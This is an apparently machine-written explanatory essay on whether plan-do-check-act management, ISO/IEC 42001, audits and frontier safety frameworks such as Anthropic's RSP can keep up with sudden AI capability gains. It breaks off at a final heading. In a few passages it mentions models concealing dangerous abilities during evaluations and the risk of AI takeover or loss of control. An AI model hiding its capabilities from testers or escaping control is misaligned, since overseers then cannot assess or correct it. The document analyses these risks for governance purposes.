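# Can plan-do-check-act management keep pace with sudden gains in AI capability?

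## The plan-do-check-act cycle and what it assumes

Plan-do-check-act (PDCA) is a repeating management cycle in which an organisation sets aims and controls, carries them out, measures the results and corrects what fell short. The cycle came out of factory quality control in the first half of the twentieth century, and Kovalevsky notes in *How is ISO 9001 structured?* (2023) that its logic now structures most management system standards. These standards specify how an organisation must run its processes, not how safe a given product must be. The best known, ISO 9001 for quality, has more than a million user organisations in 189 countries, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, a page from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

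In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, the first management system standard for artificial intelligence. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, from a bank with a chatbot to a frontier AI developer. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially in areas where it could cause serious harm. They also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. These models' abilities sometimes grow too quickly or abruptly for reviews to keep up, and it is an open question whether the plan-do-check-act cycle, which began in factories, can cope with such gains.

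### From Shewhart to the ISO standards

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, divided quality control into specification, production and inspection in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939). *Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010) traces how these steps led to plan-do-check-act. Shewhart changed the sequence from a straight line to a circle because he saw the scientific method in it: the specification is a hypothesis, production is the experiment, and inspection tests the hypothesis. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who edited Shewhart's book, taught a four-step version in Japan in 1950: design the product, make it, sell it, then test it in service and through market research. Japanese executives recast that version as plan-do-check-act, though nobody has ever claimed authorship.

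In a 1990 letter, Deming disowned plan-do-check-act as "the corruption PDCA" and asked for plan-do-study-act instead. A check compares results with a target, while a study step, as Moen and two colleagues defined it in 1991, compares them with a prediction and the theory behind it. Suppose a new AI model stays below every danger level its developer has set, yet scores three times what the developer expected. The model would pass the check, but a study step would reveal that the theory behind the forecast was wrong. The management standards adopted the check, and Moen writes in *Foundation and History of the PDSA Cycle* that PDCA serves for "implementation and compliance".

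A flour mill shows the four steps at work. Customers complain that some one-kilogram bags are light.

- **Plan:** The manager sets the aim that no bag should weigh under 1,000 grams. She suspects a worn valve on the filling machine and decides to replace it and weigh samples.
- **Do:** A fitter changes the valve on one line. Staff weigh five bags an hour for 25 eight-hour shifts, 1,000 bags in all.
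- **Check:** Before the change, 40 bags in 1,000 were light. Now one is.
- **Act:** The manager fits the new valve on every line and writes a replacement date into the maintenance schedule. Had the count stayed at 40, she would have gone back to planning with another suspect.

The mill needed five weeks to learn this, and meanwhile its other lines kept shipping underweight bags. The delay did little harm because each error was small and the mill could refund it. The cycle can go no faster than results come back, and the wait matters more in other trades. In his foreword to Shewhart's 1939 book, Deming remarked that a factory making parts by the million can soon test its predictions, while a farm researcher may need years of harvests, by which time people may have forgotten the prediction.

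ISO applies the same steps to a whole organisation. In ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the current ISO 9001, planning means setting objectives, finding resources and addressing risks. Checking means measuring processes and products against policies, objectives and requirements, then reporting the results. The cycle can apply to a single process or the entire system, so a mill can run an hourly cycle at the scales within the board's yearly cycle.

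### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) deliberately has the same main clause numbers and titles as ISO 9001. Its introduction describes a harmonised structure across management standards. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and don't mention the PDCA cycle by name. However, ISO groups the same clauses of ISO 9001 by the cycle's steps, and that grouping also applies to ISO/IEC 42001.

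| Step | Clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 Context, 5 Leadership, 6 Planning | Define the scope, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibility, assess risks, choose controls, set objectives |
| Do | 7 Support, 8 Operation | Provide competent people and resources, put the controls to work, repeat the risk and impact assessments |
| Check | 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor and measure, audit internally, hold a review by top management |
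| Act | 10 Improvement | Correct failures, remove their causes, change the system where necessary |

The boundaries between the stages of the cycle are not strict. *ISO 9001 Requirements Explained*, a practitioner's guide from Quality in Construction, puts part of clause 7 under planning. The risk assessments that an organisation repeats under clause 8 belong as much to checking as to doing.

*ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (Davies) reports that an outside body can certify that an organisation conforms to the standard. The certificate covers the organisation. Under ISO (2023), the organisation writes its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and its own management approves whatever risk remains after treatment. It also decides what to monitor and how. Annex A, the standard's list of reference controls, also covers individual AI systems. One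 control, for example, calls for verification and validation measures, but the organisation specifies the criteria for using them. No clause sets a score or a level of danger at which a model fails. Davies calls the standard "light on detail", partly as praise, because a loose standard suits companies that are building their own frameworks.

Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate while one accepts ten times as much risk as the other. ISO (2023) itself describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". In ISO 9001, too, the requirements for the management system complement those for the product, and a certified mill must still obey the law on weights. A certificate is good evidence that a developer has a procedure and follows it, but only indirect evidence about the model itself.

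### A stable process

The cycle rests on two assumptions. The older one is that the process being managed is stable, or in statistical control. Shewhart (1931) illustrated this idea in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* with the example of a person trying to write the letter *a* the same way again and again. The letters differ because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and many other small causes act on the hand, but they stay within a range that is recognisably the writer's own. Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

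Two kinds of cause disturb a process. Common causes belong to the whole system and affect everything it makes, while special causes are local and sporadic. The SAS software manual *Uses of Shewhart Charts* lists excessive humidity and poor product design as common causes, and the failure of a particular machine as a special cause. A control chart separates the two. If the mill's bags now average 1,006 grams with a standard deviation of 2 grams, limits set three standard deviations either side of the average run from 1,000 to 1,012 grams. If the weights follow a bell curve, chance alone puts only about three bags in 1,000 outside those limits. A bag of 1,003 grams therefore needs no action, but one of 985 grams almost certainly has a special cause, and somebody should check the machine.

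People who confuse the two kinds can make a process worse. Around 1920 the telephone manufacturer Western Electric found that adjusting a process to correct for each departure from the average can make the output more variable, according to the mathematics history archive MacTutor. Suppose the mill's operator resets the filler after every bag by exactly the amount that bag missed the average. Each bag then carries its own chance error minus the previous bag's. The two errors are independent, so their variances add. The variance doubles, and the standard deviation rises from 2 grams to about 2.8. Some 17 bags in 1,000 now come out light, up from one.

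Deming wanted a process to be stable before managers tried to improve it, because without a stable baseline nobody can separate the effect of a change, such as a new valve, from luck. In *Report to Management*, Deming (1972) told a large company that there is "no process, no capability, and no meaningful specifications, except in statistical control". Once the special causes are gone, a process has a definite capability, and managers can see what it will deliver and whether a change has shifted it. But in the same report he warned that charts for special causes will "fizzle out" unless management has first removed the common causes that make good work impossible, so some improvement of the system has to come before stability.

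It is not obvious how much of this applies to AI. A process can change and still be stable in Shewhart's sense, since his examples of predictable phenomena included the distance that a falling body covers in successive intervals of time, which increases as the body accelerates. AI abilities that doubled on a steady schedule would therefore count as controlled, even if the pace were alarming. But Shewhart was writing for a manufacturer who makes millions of the same kind of thing every year. A frontier developer builds a small number of models and intends each to outdo the last, which leaves few data points for calculating any limits.

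ISO/IEC 42001 does not require statistical control, and its introduction notes that continuously learning AI systems change their behaviour during use. But it still relies on a weaker form of the older assumption. An organisation must design its risk assessment so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results", and it must hold reviews at planned intervals. Those reviews protect it only if little of importance happens between them. The 2026 draft of ISO 9001 allows for "breakthrough" as well as incremental change, but by this it means changes that an organisation makes on purpose.

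### Known hazards

The other assumption is that people can name the hazards in advance. Under the planning clause, the organisation first identifies its AI risks, then estimates their consequences and likelihood, ranks them against its criteria, and only then selects controls. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, where it must justify each control it has included or left out and list every identified risk with the measures against it. A risk that nobody has identified is therefore not assessed, controlled or recorded.

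This causes a flour mill little trouble. People have milled flour for so long that any competent inspector can list what goes wrong: light bags, mould, metal fragments, dust explosions. AI developers have a shorter list. Annex C of the standard gives seven sources of risk, including poor training data, faulty hardware, a lack of transparency and the level of automation. It does not include a model gaining an ability its developers never looked for. The nearest entry is "technology readiness", which covers immature technology with "unknown factors".

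ISO presents that list as incomplete. The organisation must also assess "foreseeable misuse", review the consequences of unintended changes, and treat new risks that an assessment identifies. A developer that follows the standard in good faith will keep looking for new hazards. But someone has to recognise and describe a new hazard before the later steps can be applied to it.

### Three meanings of a sudden gain

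People call a gain in AI capability sudden for different reasons, and how well the cycle copes depends on the reason. To see the difference, suppose the longest job that AI models can finish unaided has doubled every year, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. If the trend continues, it will reach 16 hours next year.

If next year's model managed 60 hours, that would be a discontinuous gain, meaning a rise well above what the earlier trend predicted. On a control chart it would appear as a point far outside the limits, the classic sign of a special cause. But that point would appear only once the model already had the ability, and a developer that scheduled its reviews by the old trend would have scheduled them too late.

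In a faster trend, the doubling time would fall from twelve months to six. Models would then reach 32 hours next year and 128 the year after, instead of 16 and 32. No single result would have to look like a leap. After six months, models would manage 16 hours instead of the roughly 11 expected from the old trend, and an observer might put the difference down to noise. After two or three such results, the new slope would be clear, and the developer could schedule reviews closer together, provided that each review can be completed in the shorter interval.

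Smooth growth in ability can also bring sudden harm when it crosses a level where that harm becomes possible. Suppose next year's model can do 16 hours of unbroken work, exactly as forecast, and a harmful project, such as breaking into a hospital's network, takes 12. The new model could complete the project when earlier ones could not, yet a chart of ability would show nothing unusual. Frontier safety frameworks are meant to mark such points beforehand with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a framework or law requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

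Jumps in capability and faster trends strain the assumption of a stable process. If capability crosses a dangerous level smoothly, that assumption still holds, but the cycle then depends entirely on the hazards being known. A developer can use the trend to predict when a model will reach the dangerous level only if it knows what that level is. If it knows the level is 12 hours, for example, it can predict that a model will reach it about seven months after the eight-hour model, and prepare for that date.

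## The case that the cycle can keep pace

People who think the cycle can cope with sudden gains argue that it needs a stable management process, not stable technology. A developer needs to know who tests a model, who reads the results, who can stop a release and how fast a warning reaches that person. If those arrangements hold, the models can change every month. Plan-do-check-act also doesn't tie checks to fixed dates. The manager of the flour mill weighs sample bags every Monday, but she also weighs them whenever a fitter changes a valve. A developer can likewise start a new turn of the cycle when it trains a stronger model, gives an old one new tools or hears of an accident.

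*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) supports this view by comparing how long an auditor's findings stay true. Findings about a model itself, such as whether its filters block dangerous answers, become outdated fastest, because attackers invent new tricks and developers replace the model. Findings about the systems around it, such as access controls and logging, last longer. Findings about governance, such as who may override a decision to hold back a release, last longest. This ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is hard to dispute, because a company changes its chain of command far less often than its products. A developer therefore needs several cycles running at different speeds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends this, with occasional deep reviews of governance and safety culture and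 more frequent reviews of whatever changes faster.

ISO/IEC 42001 is loose enough that a developer can tighten a threshold overnight without waiting for a new edition, though that looseness also makes a certificate weak evidence about a model. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that ISO updates its standards only every five years, and they think risk management standards move too slowly for frontier AI. They want to combine the capability thresholds and evaluation triggers of the frontier frameworks with the systematic procedure of the standards. They also want developers to set clear criteria for when to update the whole system.

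### What starts a review

Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Clause 8.4 sets the same triggers for assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. Cyberday's *Evaluation of AI-related risks*, a software vendor's guide to clause 8.2, lists changes in the setting where a system operates among the triggers and calls for immediate reassessment. The standard does not specify how long the intervals should be or how large a change must be to count as significant.

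Two newer sets of rules, both written with frontier AI in mind, are more specific. Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, the same year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that, under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the power to verify what they claim.

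| Rules | By the calendar | By event |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 8.2 and 8.4 | At intervals the organisation plans | When significant changes are proposed or occur |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess the framework at least every 12 months; update the report on the most capable models at least every 6 months, with some exceptions | Run light evaluations at trigger points set in advance; reassess on reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or the case for a model's safety, no longer holds |
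| SB 53 | Review the framework at least once a year; send the state a summary of risk assessments of internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if it threatens life |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Publish a risk report every 3 to 6 months | Publish an analysis on releasing a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |

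The Code's trigger points can be amounts of training compute, stages of development or changes in who has access. At each one, the developer runs quick tests, often automated, and widens the assessment if the results warrant it. In its report on each model, the developer must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would fail. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it can manage less than 12 hours of unaided work, the length of the hospital break-in imagined earlier. If a new software tool raises the model's limit from 10 hours to 14, the case fails that day, regardless of when the next review is due. The Code states explicitly that new tools, further training and extra computing power during use can change a model after release.

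SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A large developer must describe in its framework which criteria trigger an update, and how it decides when it has modified a model enough to require a new report. Two developers could set very different thresholds for a new report and both comply.

Audits can follow events in the same way. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) puts the usual life of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major model release every 110 days, so roughly three releases would fall between audits and ten within the life of a certificate. As alternatives, they set out quarterly audits, rapid reviews on demand, continuous auditing, and a rolling risk assessment that auditors use to update their plan as the risks change. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further with "live certification", in which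 the developer keeps current records of the assumptions behind its certificate. When one of those assumptions changes materially, the auditors flag or downgrade the certificate until they have reviewed it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent auditing takes time from the people who build the models and those who make them safe.

### Anthropic's policy as a worked case

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, in September 2023. Eleven others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. The original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level. The company had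 therefore decided on the "act" step before it ran the check. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

The arrangement worked for a while. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the third level of safeguards came into force in May 2025. But it was harder than the company had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, and found that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. It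 had also left the higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more.

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this scheme on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old table of thresholds was used at once to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, to assess risk in public, and to force the company to work on safeguards. The new policy separates these purposes. It keeps capability thresholds as recommendations to the whole industry. At each one, a developer should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's own goals, which are public but not binding. The company assesses risk in regular Risk Reports.

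Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers models used by the company's own staff and systems before or without public release, if the company has determined that they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. The report describes the models' capabilities, the threats that follow from them and the existing safeguards. It then gives an overall level of risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also review the safeguards it changed, the internal deployments it approved and the roadmap goals it missed since the last report. This review resembles the study step that Deming wanted, since the company has to compare its earlier reasoning with what happened.

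Anthropic has revised the policy itself quickly, with four new versions in the nineteen weeks after version 3.0. One revision completed a full turn of the cycle. In the *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, Anthropic reported a flaw in its threshold for novel biological weapons: read literally, it would cover many existing models, because they already made weapons researchers generally more productive. The company rewrote the threshold seven weeks later, on 26 May, according to its change log. A sceptic could say that Anthropic moved a line its model had arguably crossed, but the company had published its reading of the threshold and its test results before the change, so outsiders can judge for themselves.

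Anthropic made a less flattering adjustment in 2024. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it responded by extending the interval to six months. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, which may well be right, but the change meant that evaluations were due half as often.

### The end of the promise to pause

The most disputed change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic no longer implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It argued mainly that if it paused while competitors continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

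Karnofsky added that the next thresholds implied a need for defences against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build these in time without halting development, potentially for years, or slowing it to much the same effect. The people assessing risk therefore knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could do the company great damage. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable calls, but he felt enormous pressure to find that the models had not reached the thresholds. If he is right, a drastic and automatic "act" step can bias the "check" step meant to trigger it.

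Williams and Freund accept much of this but still see a loss. A pause would have been a credible signal that a developer thought the danger serious, while a report that admits high risk and then justifies release will not provoke the same reaction. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, though the trust that helps oversee the company can now request a review. A third party examines compliance about once a year, but it checks procedure rather than outcomes, much as a certifier does under ISO/IEC 42001. Even so, Williams and Freund became less negative than they were at first, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, preferred candour to a promise it would not keep, and valued the reporting on internal models.

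Others were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision if competitors did not adopt similar commitments, though he concedes that Anthropic is responsible for making its commitments seem firmer.

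Version 3 thus strengthens the check step of Anthropic's cycle but weakens the act step. The reports come regularly, cover more models and leave staff with less reason to slant the results, but a bad result no longer obliges the company to stop. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause. Such a policy can keep pace in the sense of producing a fresh assessment of almost any new model, but the safeguards may still arrive late.

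### Learning by releasing models gradually

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also argues for learning as one goes, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The company releases models in steps, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next model. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI once expected powerful AI to arrive in a single leap. On that view, a developer should treat even weak systems with great caution, as practice, so in 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. It released four successively larger versions between February and November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI now sees progress as a series of steps and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

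Releasing an AI model to the public corresponds to the last step of Deming's 1950 cycle, the test in service. No laboratory can list everything that millions of users will try, so release exposes hazards that the planners missed, ideally while the model is still too weak for them to cause grave harm. It also gives governments and the public some experience of the technology before stronger versions arrive.

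This works only if each model resembles the last closely enough for the lessons to carry over. A discontinuous gain would prevent that. A developer's caution might too, because if the developer keeps three generations of a model in-house and releases the fourth, the public sees a large jump even though progress in the laboratory was smooth. Anthropic tried a middle course with Mythos Preview, giving it only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work, and planning to use what it learned when releasing later models.

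### How fast AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate pays too little attention to how slowly AI spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products through workplaces and institutions. Even when invention is quick, diffusion takes decades, because people have to learn new skills, firms have to reorganise, and anyone working where errors can kill has to satisfy regulators. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their plants around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The use of AI has grown since then, but there is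 still a gap between trying a tool and reorganising work around it.

If the harm from AI grows as people adopt it, a sudden gain in test scores need not cause a sudden rise in danger. A hospital that takes four years to adopt a diagnostic system can review it every year and stop after any review. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience over restrictions on the technology itself.

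But some harms can occur before AI has diffused widely. AI cannot displace millions of clerks until thousands of employers have changed how they work, whereas a cyberattack needs only one competent attacker with access to a model. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders gain the same tools, and Anthropic's partners did use the model for defence, but they had a head start because Anthropic chose to give them one. There is also little delay inside an AI developer, whose staff can use a new model weeks before anyone outside sees it. The argument from diffusion is therefore strong for a bank that uses a chatbot but much weaker for the company that trained the model.

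### When nobody notices the event

An event can start a review only if somebody notices it, and people may miss a change that nobody made deliberately. SB 53's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and Anthropic's 30 days run from its own determination that an internal model is riskier. The EU Code requires reasonable grounds for belief. When a user finds that an old model can do something dangerous, the model itself has not changed, so an organisation could argue in good faith that clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 does not apply.

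Mythos Preview was the first test of Anthropic's new triggers. Early signs in training suggested that it would be unusually capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Testing revealed a leap in the ability to attack software, and on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, the company published its analysis and explained why it would not make the model generally available. But Anthropic states that its policy did not require this decision. Staff caught the danger because they looked for more than the policy required. Version 3.0, which took effect on the day internal use began, had dropped the earlier policy's references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund observed.

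Anthropic also discovered oversights late in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do, and it was not confident that it had found every such problem. Many of its most objective tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The company had to rely more on performance trends, which are noisy and backward-looking, and on the impressions of its own staff. A trigger that depends on a model being "significantly more capable" is hard to apply when the tests can no longer measure the difference.

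More sensitive triggers would help only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a model's behaviour can change subtly or gradually, and calls for automated monitoring and an agreed definition of a material change. It also warns auditors against overreacting. If every small fluctuation set off a review, the developer would repeat the mistake of the mill operator who reset the filler after each bag, and staff would soon learn to ignore the triggers.

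A sturdier remedy is to tie reviews to events the developer already knows about, such as doubling its training compute, connecting a model to the internet or giving a thousand more employees access. The EU Code allows trigger points of this kind. Regularly scheduled reviews can serve as a backup, so that a missed event goes unexamined for months rather than years. With both in place, the cycle will usually start on time, but its findings will still depend on which tests people run. A model can pass all of them if none covers its new ability.

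## The case that the cycle cannot keep pace

Critics of the plan-do-check-act cycle describe two ways a review could start on time, use the right tests and still come too late. Capability might jump, so that a model becomes dangerous between one check and the next. Or it might rise smoothly, but so fast that no institution could finish a turn of the cycle before its findings went out of date. Critics also argue that the cycle relies on people correcting mistakes, and that some mistakes with AI might cause irreversible harm and leave nobody able to correct them. Evidence of smooth progress counts heavily against jumps, but it does little to weaken the arguments about speed and irreversible harm.

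### A jump between two checks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects sharp gains in AI capability, partly because of how human intelligence evolved. A human brain differs only modestly from a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build nuclear power plants. If a small biological change could produce so many abilities at once, a small change in an AI's design might do the same.

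Such a jump would cause trouble even if the developer tested the new model immediately. In the earlier example, models can finish eight-hour jobs and the trend points to 16 hours next year. Suppose an attack on a power grid takes 40 hours of work. The trend won't reach that level for more than two years, so the developer plans to finish its safeguards in two. If next year's model can finish 60-hour jobs, the first test will reveal the problem, but the safeguards will still be a year away. The developer will then have to either withhold the model or use it without those safeguards.

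Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* is a blog post about Yudkowsky's long debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It says that the slower the change people expect, the less they need to get every technical detail right beforehand, and the more they should work on steering governments and companies as the technology arrives.

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, doubts that large jumps will come. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that somebody will make a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, because the worse version is easier to make. He answers the point about chimpanzees by noting that evolution never selected them for usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he added that training favours models that do impressive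 things, which makes it hard for a model to conceal its abilities. If he is right, some earlier model would have managed 30 hours, and the developer would have had warning.

Yudkowsky counters that progress that looks gradual in hindsight, on a graph of the right quantity, may not have looked gradual at the time. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while observers can measure it only vaguely. After six years its IQ is 73, well below the average person's, and a year later it is 219. The growth is steady, and someone with a good measure could have predicted the seventh year's result. The strength of the argument from jumps therefore depends partly on measurement, including whether "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear from nowhere in larger models, look sudden only because of how they are scored.

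### Smooth growth that outruns review

Christiano's own view of AI takeoff offers institutions little comfort. His 2018 essay defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. In 2022 he wrote that AI would probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, and might take only months.

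Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes AI progress that is continuous but very steep, like the face of Mount Everest. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. ISO normally reviews a published standard every five years to decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it, so the entire change could happen between two reviews of ISO/IEC 42001.

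The essay *When Governance Falls Behind* (Lingenfelter, 2026) argues that correction works only if the loop closes faster than the thing it governs changes. People have to observe a problem, interpret it, report it to someone with authority, act, and then observe the result, and every stage takes time. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a week responds to the room but can't control a furnace. Lingenfelter contrasts AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. The warning lost force as it was passed up, but the booster joints did not change while people argued. At an AI developer, every warning could reach the top intact and still describe an older model.

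Suppose a developer needs six months to find a danger, build a safeguard and put it into use. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every year, the newest model will handle tasks about 1.4 times as long by the time the safeguard is ready. If it doubles every two months, the tasks will be eight times as long. Growth is smooth in both cases, but a safeguard with a modest margin might still work at the slower rate and would probably fail at the faster one.

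The gap would widen further if AI took over AI research. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano explains that better models would then supply more and better automated researchers, which would produce still better models. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano guesses that this will take several months to several years. He thinks that within six months of full automation, the field could make more algorithmic progress than it has in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At that pace, roughly eighteen times the old one, the three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports would bring as much algorithmic progress as four and a half to nine years did before.

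Christiano calls the evidence for this feedback loop very uncertain. In September 2026 he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three, figures he presented as personal beliefs rather than the output of a model. Two months later he described the risk of an AI takeover within a year as closer to 10% than 1%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will advance. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Even a 20% chance is too high for a developer to plan its reviews as though the old pace were certain to last.

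The best reply is that institutions can speed up too. AI can run tests and read logs, so a developer's checks could speed up along with its research. Christiano argued in 2022 that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up work on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for powerful AI arriving soon but gradually, and judges it stronger than many people in AI safety seem to think. OpenAI's strategy assumes that this path is the safest.

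Some steps are hard to speed up, however. A laboratory trial with human participants takes as long as it ever did, and board members still need time to understand what they are approving. A developer that uses AI for the checking must also be able to trust it. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano gave no current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The hope is that AIs will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion. Developers could instead slow their research to match their checks, but then the cycle would keep pace only because something outside it had slowed the research.

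### Harm that nobody can undo

The argument from irreversibility would hold even if AI progressed slowly. It has four steps:

1. Older high-risk industries, such as aviation, became safer largely by learning from accidents.
2. Plan-do-check-act works in the same way, so it needs errors that people can survive and correct.
3. Some harms from AI may be permanent or worldwide.
4. For those harms, the safeguards have to work before the first failure, because the failure can't serve as a lesson.

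The third step needs care, since most serious accidents are irreversible for somebody, but others can still learn from them. If flour dust explodes and destroys a mill, its owner can't go back and improve the ventilation, but every other miller can read the accident report. Investigators also use the wreckage from fatal air crashes to make later flights safer. A harm defeats the cycle only if it takes away people's power to act on the lesson, as a permanent loss of control over AI would, or kills so many people that no one could accept those deaths as a way to learn, as an engineered pandemic might.

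Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, make a moderate version of the argument. They say that some harms could be irreversible or global, so learning from accidents is potentially inadequate for AI. They add that capabilities may improve unpredictably, that models might conceal dangerous abilities during tests, and that competition pushes companies to put speed first. They still support risk management, but want developers to search for unknown risks, choose safeguards in advance, leave a safety margin below each threshold, and halt development or deployment if they cannot put the required controls in place. In plan-do-check-act terms, they want far more of the work done in the planning step.

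By that standard the companies were doing badly. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They concluded that the frameworks might serve better as tools for "internal iteration" than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account. So the developers had built something like an improvement cycle, but Stelling and colleagues thought the gravest risks called for commitments made in advance. The scores cover only what the companies had written down by late 2025, before Anthropic's version 3, so they may miss practices that were never written down.

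Most harm from AI can be reversed, or at least survived, which is the strongest reply to the argument. A bank can repay customers whom its chatbot misled. A company can restore a database that a coding agent deleted, if it kept a copy. For hazards like these, the cycle works as well as it does in a mill. But the number of hazards the cycle handles is a poor measure of how much risk it addresses. If 99 hazards could each cost a million dollars and one could kill a million people, a cycle that handles only the 99 addresses very little of the risk. The argument is a good reason for a frontier developer not to rely on the cycle for a few of its hazards, but almost no reason for an ordinary user of AI to distrust it.

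### The first critical attempt

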